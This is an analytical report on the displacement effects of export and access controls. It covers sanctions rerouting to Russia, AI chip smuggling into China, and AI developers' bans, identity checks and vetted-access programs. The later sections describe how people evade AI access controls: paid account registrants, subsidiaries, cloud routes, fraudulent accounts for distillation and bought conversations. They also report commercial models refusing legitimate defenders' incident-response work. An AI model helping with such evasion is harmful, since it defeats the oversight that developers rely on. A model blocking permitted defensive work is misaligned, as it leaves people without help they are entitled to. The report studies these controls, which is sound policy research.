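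After 2022 the gap reversed. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) found that some European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan never arrived. These countries share a customs union with Russia, and trucks and trains often cross Russia to reach them.

The two entries rarely match exactly, partly because import values include freight and insurance, so the evidence is a sudden change in their ratio. From 2017 to 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded 89 to 110 percent of the vehicle parts that the EU and Britain reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30 percent. Across all goods, more than $2 billion of exports to the three countries did not appear in their import records in 2022, and the same was true in 2023. Chupilkin and colleagues found no such change in Europe's trade with India, which has no land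 border with the customs union.

Mirror statistics miss goods that reach Kazakhstan and then go on to Russia. To find those, economists compare the growth in exports of sanctioned goods and other goods, both to Kazakhstan and to the rest of the world. Suppose exports to Kazakhstan rise by 80 percent for sanctioned goods and 40 percent for other goods, while both grow equally elsewhere. Dividing 1.8 by 1.4 gives about 1.29, an extra rise of 29 percent for sanctioned goods. The comparison with other goods removes general growth in Kazakh demand, and the comparison with the rest of the world removes worldwide changes in demand for sanctioned goods. The actual extra rise for the three countries was 20 to 45 percent, depending on the type of good. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

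A surge in exports to one of Russia's neighbors is circumstantial evidence of rerouting, as the research institute Brookings acknowledged, because trade totals don't track individual shipments. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses better evidence from Russian customs records, which list both the country that shipped a good and the country that made it.

### How much of the lost trade came back

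Russia's direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55 percent relative to other imports, and by nearly 72 percent by the end of 2023. Over the same period, imports of those products from ten countries on relatively good terms with Russia, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, rose by nearly 150 percent. That rise started from a much smaller base, so total imports of the sanctioned products still fell by 27 percent.

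Chupilkin and colleagues found that trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan offset less than 10 percent of the fall in Europe's direct exports to Russia. This is compatible with the much larger offset that Egorov and colleagues found, because most of the replacement goods came through bigger trading partners. Looking only at the obvious neighbors can therefore be misleading. The offset also varied widely by product. Extra exports to the three countries made up for over half of the lost direct sales in more than 450 product lines, and for all of the lost laptop sales.

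Egorov and colleagues found that nearly all of the extra goods Russia bought from friendly countries had been made somewhere else, about two thirds of them in countries that had sanctioned Russia. This suggests that, although China's sales to Russia grew, Russia mostly kept buying the same Western products through middlemen rather than replacing them with Chinese ones. The true share of Western goods may be higher, because some importers had a reason to lie about where a product was made.

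Revenue at Russian companies that had relied on sanctioned goods fell by 14 percent relative to similar companies, and by about 20 percent in science and technology, with no recovery in 2023. It would probably have fallen much less if unrecorded smuggling had made up for most of the fall in recorded imports.

Tighter rules reduced some of the rerouting. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and the amount of these goods going missing on the way then fell relative to other goods. Rerouting was also weaker for products whose buyers usually need a letter of credit, probably because the issuing banks have to check their customers. The intermediary countries had less reason to help stop it. In 2022 the extra trade was worth 8 to 11 percent of annual output in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, and incentives like that make a weakest-link control hard to maintain.

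### Battlefield goods

Western governments keep a common list of 50 types of goods that Russia needs most for its weapons, from computer chips to machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period, even though the war had increased its need for them. Direct sales from the sanctioning countries practically ended. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent.

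In an earlier draft, Egorov and colleagues reported the less encouraging result that the sanctions had not reduced imports of the components that go directly into weapons. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Egorov and colleagues measured the change relative to unsanctioned goods, and they reported in the same draft that the total value of these components stayed below its 2021 level. The two teams also used different lists and data. Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on what Russia's trading partners report, and those partners have reasons to hide sales. For some chips, Hong Kong replaced the volumes that Western countries used to supply, which could mean that Western chips were still reaching Russia.

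Other evidence also suggests a particular determination to reroute military goods. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, found that countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to sell it military goods. Computer-controlled machine tools, which make precision parts, were the only category on the common list in which Russia's imports rose.

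By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for the listed goods, a markup of about 300 percent. Yet its markup over the world price was below 50 percent for most of the war. Both figures can be true if China normally charges less than the world price. Suppose China sells a part to other customers for $10, the world price is $30 and Russia pays $40. Russia's markup is then 300 percent over what other customers pay China and 33 percent over the world price. Russia also pays lower prices to non-Chinese suppliers, which explains part of the difference.

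Estimates of the price increase vary a lot. A study by a Bank of Finland institute, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), found that the price of controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 percent for everyone else. Chupilkin and colleagues put the extra rise for sanctioned Chinese goods at only 10 to 15 percent through 2023. Some of the increase may reflect Russian buyers choosing better products rather than paying more for the same ones, since those who once bought German machines may now want the best Chinese ones.

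Even a large markup may matter little to an army if the parts are a small share of a missile's cost. The fall in quantity probably hurt Russia's military more than higher prices did, just as shortages in the 1980s hurt Iraq more than brokers' fees did.

### AI chips and the rules on selling them to China

Advanced AI chips should be easier to control than most goods on the Russian list, because Nvidia designs most of these chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced designs. But the chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies in many countries. Controls on ephedrine had the same weakness. Newspaper investigations in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers of banned chips inside China, where selling them is legal. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* therefore proposes certifying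 distributors and requiring them to use approved shippers.

The United States began restricting advanced chips by their technical characteristics in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, which complied with the new limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20. It lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted H20 imports. By April 2026, American controls had formally loosened again, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), though it was unclear how many more chips would legally reach China.

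Smuggling probably replaced only part of the supply China lost during the months without the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Legal H20 imports had supplied about 220,000 H100-equivalents since 2024. If they arrived evenly over about a year, China lost around 55,000 in three months without them. Smuggling was already common before April, so some of the 44,000 would probably have arrived anyway.

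### What prosecutors have alleged

In the largest American case, prosecutors indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion in servers with Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did.

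A second large entry in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes from Bloomberg, which reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may be in China, but the gap doesn't prove it.

These two cases make up about 89 percent of the computing power in the list, which totals roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the others are far smaller. For example, the plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. The total could fall sharply if one large allegation proved wrong, or double if investigators found two more schemes of that size.

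Inspections haven't reliably exposed diversion either. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen cited a report that smugglers had disguised other servers as the ones inspectors were coming to see.

### How analysts estimate the total

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled into China in 2023 (CNAS, 2023). Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was seriously undermining the controls. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

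That estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI's version uses 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Values near the middle, 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, give 117,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, which raises this example to about 143,000. Sales per seller affect the estimate most, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom.

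Epoch AI also estimated the total from alleged diversions, adjusting for those that nobody has discovered. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from known cases reached China. If investigators and reporters find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they find 10 percent, it is 1.5 million, and if they find 80 percent, it is under 190,000. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

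The combined estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk had earlier arrived at a lower figure:

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
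| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is the median of a separate simulation.)

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for part of its own estimate. Epoch AI's two approaches also rely on some of the same news reports and may count some of the same chips. Much of the gap between the 2025 estimates comes from Epoch AI's assumption that a larger share of the smuggled chips were newer, more powerful models.

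The apparent jump from probably hundreds of chips in 2023 to about 140,000 in 2024 is uncertain for similar reasons. Smuggling very likely grew, because the October 2023 rules made it more profitable and more chips were available to divert. But reporters also looked much harder for it in 2024.

### Whether the controls limited Chinese computing power

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the world's. This implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the world total, and would have had about 6 percent without the smuggled chips. Many chips therefore got past the controls, but China's share was still small for the world's second-largest economy.

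That share doesn't measure what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have bought without them. Prices are somewhat better evidence that the controls had an effect. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Such a markup matters more for AI chips than for drug ingredients or missile parts, because chips are a large part of the cost of AI computing. If they make up half the cost of a data center, paying double for them raises the total by 50 percent.

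Chinese companies can also legally rent computing power in data centers outside China. American rules generally allow this if the customer isn't under sanctions and the use isn't prohibited. Epoch AI's estimate excludes this rented computing power, so Chinese companies may have much more than the chips inside the country provide. Renting is still better for the United States than smuggling in one respect, because it can order a foreign data center's American suppliers to stop serving it, but can't recover chips smuggled into China.

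Stockpiling was also easier for Chinese chip buyers than it had been for Russia. The 2022 sanctions came with little warning, while the chip rules tightened in stages, which gave buyers a reason to order before the next one. The $18 billion of H20 imports may include some stockpiling, though ordinary demand could also explain them. Chips also last for years, whereas a laboratory uses up a precursor in one batch, so a smuggled shipment adds to China's computing power long after the smuggling route has closed.

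Critics of the controls argue that they sped up China's own chip production by giving domestic firms customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. China's decision to restrict the H20 after Washington had allowed its export again fits this argument, since a government that wanted as much computing power as possible right away would have let the chips in. China may have wanted to build up its own suppliers, or may no longer have trusted American ones. But it was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can't be the only reason its production grew.

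The United States also restricts the equipment China needs to make advanced chips, which hurts the same Chinese firms that the chip controls help. Epoch AI's figures combine domestic production with legal imports, so it is hard to tell from them which effect is larger. The smuggling suggests that Chinese chips were not yet a good substitute in 2024 and 2025. According to CNAS, buyers wanted American chips for their better performance, larger supply and more mature software. If Chinese chips catch up, the markup on smuggled American chips should shrink even if the American rules stay strict.

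## Records from AI developers on bans, restricted access and open alternatives

Unlike chip controls, which affect who can build and run powerful AI models, AI access controls affect who can use them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explain their access rules in some detail, but much less is public about what people do after a company turns them away.

### Regional blocks and identity checks

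Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China, but its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that Chinese companies kept using it, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. Iraq's buyers had similarly turned to subsidiaries that export rules didn't reach. Anthropic responded in September 2025 by ending sales to firms with majority Chinese ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

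Anthropic also asks some users to prove who they are. Its *Identity verification* tells individuals to have ready a physical government photo ID and a phone for a possible live selfie, and requires organizations to give their legal name and other details. According to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI "occasionally" asks ordinary users for similar proof. Most people who chat with these models probably never face such a check.

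For a few weeks in 2026 the US government imposed a much stricter limit. On June 12 Anthropic announced that it had received an order to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*), presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. The government lifted the order at the end of June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

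### Approved users for cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

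OpenAI's program for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Blue, to most defenders, for jobs such as analyzing malicious software. The higher tier, Red, covers more sensitive work, such as confirming that an attack on a software flaw would succeed. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had these arrangements:

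| Program | Models with fewer restrictions | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Approved individuals and organizations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Cyber | Users approved for the higher tier |
| Daybreak Red with a further approval | GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations approved for that model, connecting from listed internet addresses |
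| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted life scientists |

Blue users can use GPT-6 Astra, but with the same cyber safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Approved users can still get a refusal if a request looks offensive or ambiguous, and they may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

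Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who apply for Daybreak need a paid plan, a government ID check and bank-style know-your-customer checks. Since October 1, they have also needed a physical security key to keep their access. The key makes approved accounts harder to steal but doesn't prevent misuse by approved users.

The checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked those users to reapply. Access controls can also hinder legitimate users who lack approval or whose requests a model misinterprets. Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

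Fable 5.2's safeguards seem to make it only slightly less useful for ordinary scientific work. On one test of scientific research tasks, it scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The loss would probably be much larger for a biologist who studies dangerous pathogens.

Anthropic's figures also show how much depends on refusals rather than on vetting. On one of its cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.2, which is reserved for vetted organizations, scored 76.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which is not, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers therefore already use a model with a large part of the restricted ability. If one of them got past the safeguards on Opus, the vetting program for Mythos would make little difference.

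### Benefits that displacement can't cancel

Restricted access can give defenders time to repair software before attackers have a comparable model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations an early version of Mythos through Project Glasswing. They had found over 10,000 serious security flaws by the time Anthropic added about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw with any model, so switching to a rival developer's model doesn't reduce this benefit. By contrast, refusing a chemical sale can lose most of its effect if the buyer goes to another supplier.

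The 10,000 flaws can't be counted as 10,000 prevented attacks, though, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it, and attackers can learn from a published repair where to look in systems whose owners haven't installed it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, in a test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public flaw in the core of Windows.

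Anthropic has also started to offer Mythos's results without access to the model. Business customers can have it scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't give it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. The service resembles the versions of pseudoephedrine that are harder to turn into methamphetamine, since legitimate users get most of the benefit in a form that is harder to misuse. But attackers could also use a list of flaws, so the arrangement still depends on customers scanning only their own code.

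### What the ban figures measure

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company reversed 42,000. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a short Chinese history of Claude account bans, gives these and other figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale.

Users won about 11 percent of the appeals. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true number could be much lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But many people who lose an account unfairly may not appeal, and some appeals probably fail when they should succeed. One user, who had kept his account for over a year despite the block on China, lost it because the system classified him as under 18.

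The number of banned accounts can also overstate the number of people or businesses banned, because one of them can run many accounts. Anthropic described a single reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Banning them all would add 20,000 to the count, although the company had acted against only one business. If the reseller replaced every account and Anthropic banned the replacements, the count would rise by another 20,000 without any reduction in misuse.

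According to the prospectus, 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 also came from customers it later found had broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 to $2.3 billion. 袁 thinks Chinese users account for much of this, but the figure covers every kind of violation. It leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't found, so the total could be higher. It may also include money from customers who followed the rules for months before breaking them.

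These sums create a conflict of interest that a government licensing office doesn't have, because the company loses a paying customer with every correct ban. Anthropic banned many accounts anyway, so the lost revenue evidently isn't decisive, but it is a reason to want someone outside the company to check the figures.

### Resold access

People who can't open an account can pay someone else to open one. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* describes how resellers recruited Indonesians to register Claude accounts, buy subscriptions and complete identity checks for customers in China. One woman earned about $1 for a job. A student who recruited others said each completed job paid about $3, split between her and the recruit. She estimated that she had recruited about 20 people, none of whom needed to know who would use the accounts.

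This is the same weakness that let groups pool pharmacy purchases of cold medicine. The ID is real and the person showing it is within the rules, but someone else gets the product. At $3 an account, recruiting people for 20,000 accounts would cost $60,000, plus the subscriptions, which a large company could easily pay. Evasion usually favors organizations with money and contacts, but a reseller can spread the cost over many customers and sell the same access to people who have neither.

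The checks sometimes hinder resellers. Some recruits had to pass a face check, and the job ended if they failed. This raises the resellers' costs, but nobody has published figures on how much, or on how many customers gave up as a result.

Large firms had other ways to reach Claude. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including the financial firm Ant, had used Claude's coding tool "through workarounds", according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and lists overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft Azure as alleged routes. If the reports are right, the 2025 ownership rule had not closed the gap it was meant to close. Anthropic said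 it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

### Copying models through fraudulent accounts

Some users want Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from doing it with Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Accusations against other companies followed:

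| Date | Accused | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | About 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek | | 151 million in one Alibaba operation |

The June figures come from a letter to two US senators, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figures appear in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a trade press report.

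The three developers accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It has not released the underlying records, and it competes with the firms it accuses. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, which gives Anthropic's account some support. OpenAI is also a competitor, but the two companies were describing different services.

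Anthropic may have searched more thoroughly, so the rise from 16 million exchanges to 151 million doesn't prove that copying grew tenfold. If both Alibaba figures describe one campaign, the count rose fivefold between June and September, which could reflect continued copying or a closer look at old records.

The accounts in these campaigns are also a tiny share of all banned accounts. The 25,000 linked to Alibaba equal about 0.2 percent of the accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. A company's ban total could therefore fall sharply while copying got worse, or the reverse.

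Anthropic gives two reasons for treating copying as a security problem. A copied model probably won't keep the original's safeguards, and copying lets Chinese developers make up for some of the chips they can't buy. The first reason is plausible, but the second is harder to judge. Anthropic says that rivals' progress depends "in significant part" on American models but doesn't test how good those rivals would have been without them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain much of a model's general ability, though they could have helped with particular skills, since they concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers.

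### Whether banned users return or switch

The best evidence of what happens after a ban concerns the resellers who serve these developers. Anthropic says that when it closes one of their accounts, a new one replaces it. It also caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in both the February and September accusations. They may have continued after Anthropic exposed them, or the later report may include older activity. By the September report, the methods had expanded to include using stolen credit cards and buying other users' conversations from resellers. A company that buys conversations doesn't need a Claude account, so banning accounts can't stop it directly.

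The evidence on individual users is mostly anecdotal. 袁 reports that people in China have swapped advice on appealing bans since 2024. Some recovered old accounts, while others lost new ones within a minute. Anyone in China can use Chinese models instead, so those who still pay a reseller for Claude evidently think it is worth the trouble, much as Chinese companies paid extra for smuggled Nvidia chips. But people who happily switched to a Chinese model have no reason to post about bans, so these anecdotes are weak evidence of how common switching is.

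All of this evidence is about companies and developers who wanted a good model for ordinary work or for training, so it may not predict well how criminals behave. A fraudster who needs a convincing letter has many adequate models to choose from and, if blocked from one, may switch to another.

### Open-weight models

People who lose access to a company's service can also download an open-weight model, which nobody can ban them from using. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks and warned against drawing wider conclusions from that estimate.

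The warning matters because a general gap is weak evidence about any one kind of misuse. If a task needs only what the leading models could do a year ago, an open-weight model can probably do it already, and a user banned from Claude loses some convenience at most. A banned user who needs the newest abilities has to wait for open-weight models to catch up, and may then need expensive computers to run one. The gap may also differ between cyber skills and biology, where a person still has to do laboratory work.

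The gap would grow if copying from closed models has helped developers of open-weight models and the companies being copied managed to stop it. The firms accused in February included makers of some of the best-known open-weight models, and TechInformed noted that all three had models in the top 15 on a performance ranking. Without an estimate of how much the copying helped them, nobody can say how many months stopping it would add to the gap.

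### Why each company sees only part of the picture

Suppose a developer bans 1,000 people for fraud. Of these, 300 give up, 350 open new accounts, 200 move to a rival's model and 150 download an open-weight one. If the developer recognizes only 100 of those who came back, it might conclude that the ban stopped 90 percent of the people it banned, when it stopped only 30 percent. Those who quit, switched or came back unnoticed all look the same in its records.

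Adding up different companies' bans doesn't help. If the rival catches 120 of the 200 people who moved there, the two companies will have reported 1,220 bans (1,000 + 100 + 120) of the same 1,000 people. The total rose partly because people moved to the rival, although a reader might take the increase as a sign of more prevention.

A developer can't calculate the weighted displacement quotient from its own records alone. It knows roughly what happened on its own service, which is A in the formula, but B also requires data on misuse of rival services and open-weight models. Rivals have records for their own services, but nobody has them for open-weight models, because a downloaded model can run on a private computer without sending any record to its developer. The developer also needs a comparison group, C, that the ban didn't affect.

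The June 2026 suspension could have been a good test of whether users move to other services when they lose access to a model. Two leading models became unavailable on the same day and returned within weeks, so any such move should have caused a sudden rise and fall in traffic to other services. But the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which made one obvious alternative harder to get. A useful study would have had to combine records from several companies and separate harmful use from that of ordinary customers who also needed a replacement.

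Companies have begun to share some of what they know. Anthropic passes technical details of distillation campaigns to other developers, cloud providers and officials. In April 2026 a White House memo committed the government to share intelligence about foreign campaigns with American developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Australia Group members similarly tell one another about licenses they have refused. Sharing information could reveal when a company banned by one developer moves to a rival, and it provided some of the confirmation that Anthropic received in February.

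Evidence about people who move to an open-weight model will have to come from other sources. Police who seize a suspect's computer may find the model on it, along with messages showing whether the person had tried other services first. Even a modest number of such cases would show which banned users had switched, though only among those the police caught.

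## What the chemical and export cases predict for AI access controls

AI developers can't follow the people they turn away, so forecasts about access controls have to rely partly on what blocked buyers of chemicals and machine parts did. That record suggests that AI access controls should work for some months against people with little money or skill, and much less well after that. The forecast rests on six features, and AI differs from chemicals on most of them:

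| Feature | Chemicals and exports | AI models | Effect on AI access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable suppliers | From one broker to thousands of pharmacies | A few leaders, with many others months behind | Helps strongly, but briefly |
| Speed of substitution | Two months to several years | Roughly four to seven months | Hurts moderately |
| Consumed or copied | Each batch uses up the input | Anyone can copy open weights without limit | Hurts very strongly once weights are public |
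| Visibility of use | The seller sees the sale but not the use | The developer sees requests to its own service only | Helps strongly until users leave the service |
| Lawful demand | Tiny for nerve agents, huge for cold medicine | Huge | Hurts moderately |
| Skill still needed | Often scarcer than the materials | The model may supply some of it | Probably helps, but nobody has tested this well |

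### Suppliers and substitutes

Only a few companies make the most capable models, so together they could cut off nearly the whole supply, much as the 1995 and 2007 closures nearly did for methamphetamine makers. One company acting alone would achieve less, because its rivals can quickly take on more customers. If those rivals can double their output (k = 1 in the shortage formula), removing half the supply leaves no shortfall.

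A shortage of chips could slow that expansion. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that officials cited limited computing power as one reason when the White House stalled the rollout of Anthropic's Mythos to more firms. But a single attacker needs little computing power, so a shortage that affects large customers probably wouldn't prevent him from getting access. The number of suppliers also keeps growing, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason why limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible over time.

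A wait of four to seven months for a substitute is longer than the two to four months Russia took to set up new import routes. The substitute's price is more unusual. Iraq and Russia both paid extra for rerouted goods, but an open-weight model can cost less than the model it replaces. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites UK government estimates that one long run in a simulated computer network cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The runs used equal amounts of text but were not necessarily equally successful, and the prices exclude the attacker's labor. Still, someone who switches to an adequate open model may have no financial reason to switch back.

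### Copying and visibility

A methamphetamine producer needs more ephedrine for every batch, so a supplier can cut off a customer it has served before. A developer can also cut off a user of a hosted model, but a user has to download open weights only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that nobody can recall open weights once they are released and that users can more easily remove safeguards from open-weight models.

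Copying a model's weights is free, but running the model costs money. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips for its largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, according to Commey, and few individuals own close to that many. Others can pay a hosting company to run the model, which would let the company check its customers, or they can use a smaller, less capable model.

Hosted AI models are easier to monitor than chemicals because the developer can read users' requests, while a pharmacist can't see what a customer does with the tablets. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found Claude being used "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. Probably nobody would have noticed if the same people had used a downloaded model.

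Being able to monitor users also gives developers a reason not to ban everyone they could. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing off open models moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Banning a determined user from a hosted service can likewise push them somewhere harder to monitor. In some cases it may be better to watch the account for a while and tell the police, as long as the model refuses the dangerous requests in the meantime.

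### Lawful users and missing skill

AI models have far more lawful uses than nerve agent precursors do, including defense against attacks. Controls on these models can hinder defenders, whereas controls on cold medicine never stopped anyone from investigating a methamphetamine laboratory. After AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyze. Commercial models blocked their requests because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. Commey warns that one incident can't show how often this happens.

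Governments also have trouble telling lawful AI users from the rest. A chemical exporter can at least check a delivery address. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable covered even foreigners working legally in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) confirms that the company couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice.

The best reason to think AI controls could do better than chemical controls is that an attacker who has the chemicals still needs skill. If a model can supply the practical knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, restricting access to the model could hold back a group that purchase limits would not.

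How much access to a capable model helps an attacker depends on the kind of attack. A computer attacker mostly needs skill, so a model could help a lot. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory experience. Blocking access to the model removes only part of what that person needs, but governments can control some of the rest.

### What a five-month delay is worth

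Suppose people make 10 attempts a month to use a new model for serious cyberattacks, access controls block 60 percent of them, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months. The controls then block at most 10 × 0.6 × 5, or 30 attempts.

If 12 of those people succeed with another service or an older method, the controls have prevented 18 attempts by the time the open model appears. If 10 of the remaining 18 people then try again with the open model, the controls have permanently stopped only eight attempts. They have delayed the other 10, which still helps if the targets are better protected by then.

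Like other controls that mainly stop amateurs, AI access controls are likely to block the less harmful attempts, so blocking 60 percent of attempts would probably prevent less than 60 percent of the harm.

Defenders' work during the delay can matter more than the blocking. Suppose software owners repair enough flaws in those five months to make 20 percent of later attempts fail. If people keep making 10 attempts a month, the repairs prevent 24 successful attacks over the following year, three times the eight attempts the controls stopped for good.

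Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time. They have to put protection in place before capable attackers get a substitute on their own, and before the public release of an equal model. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

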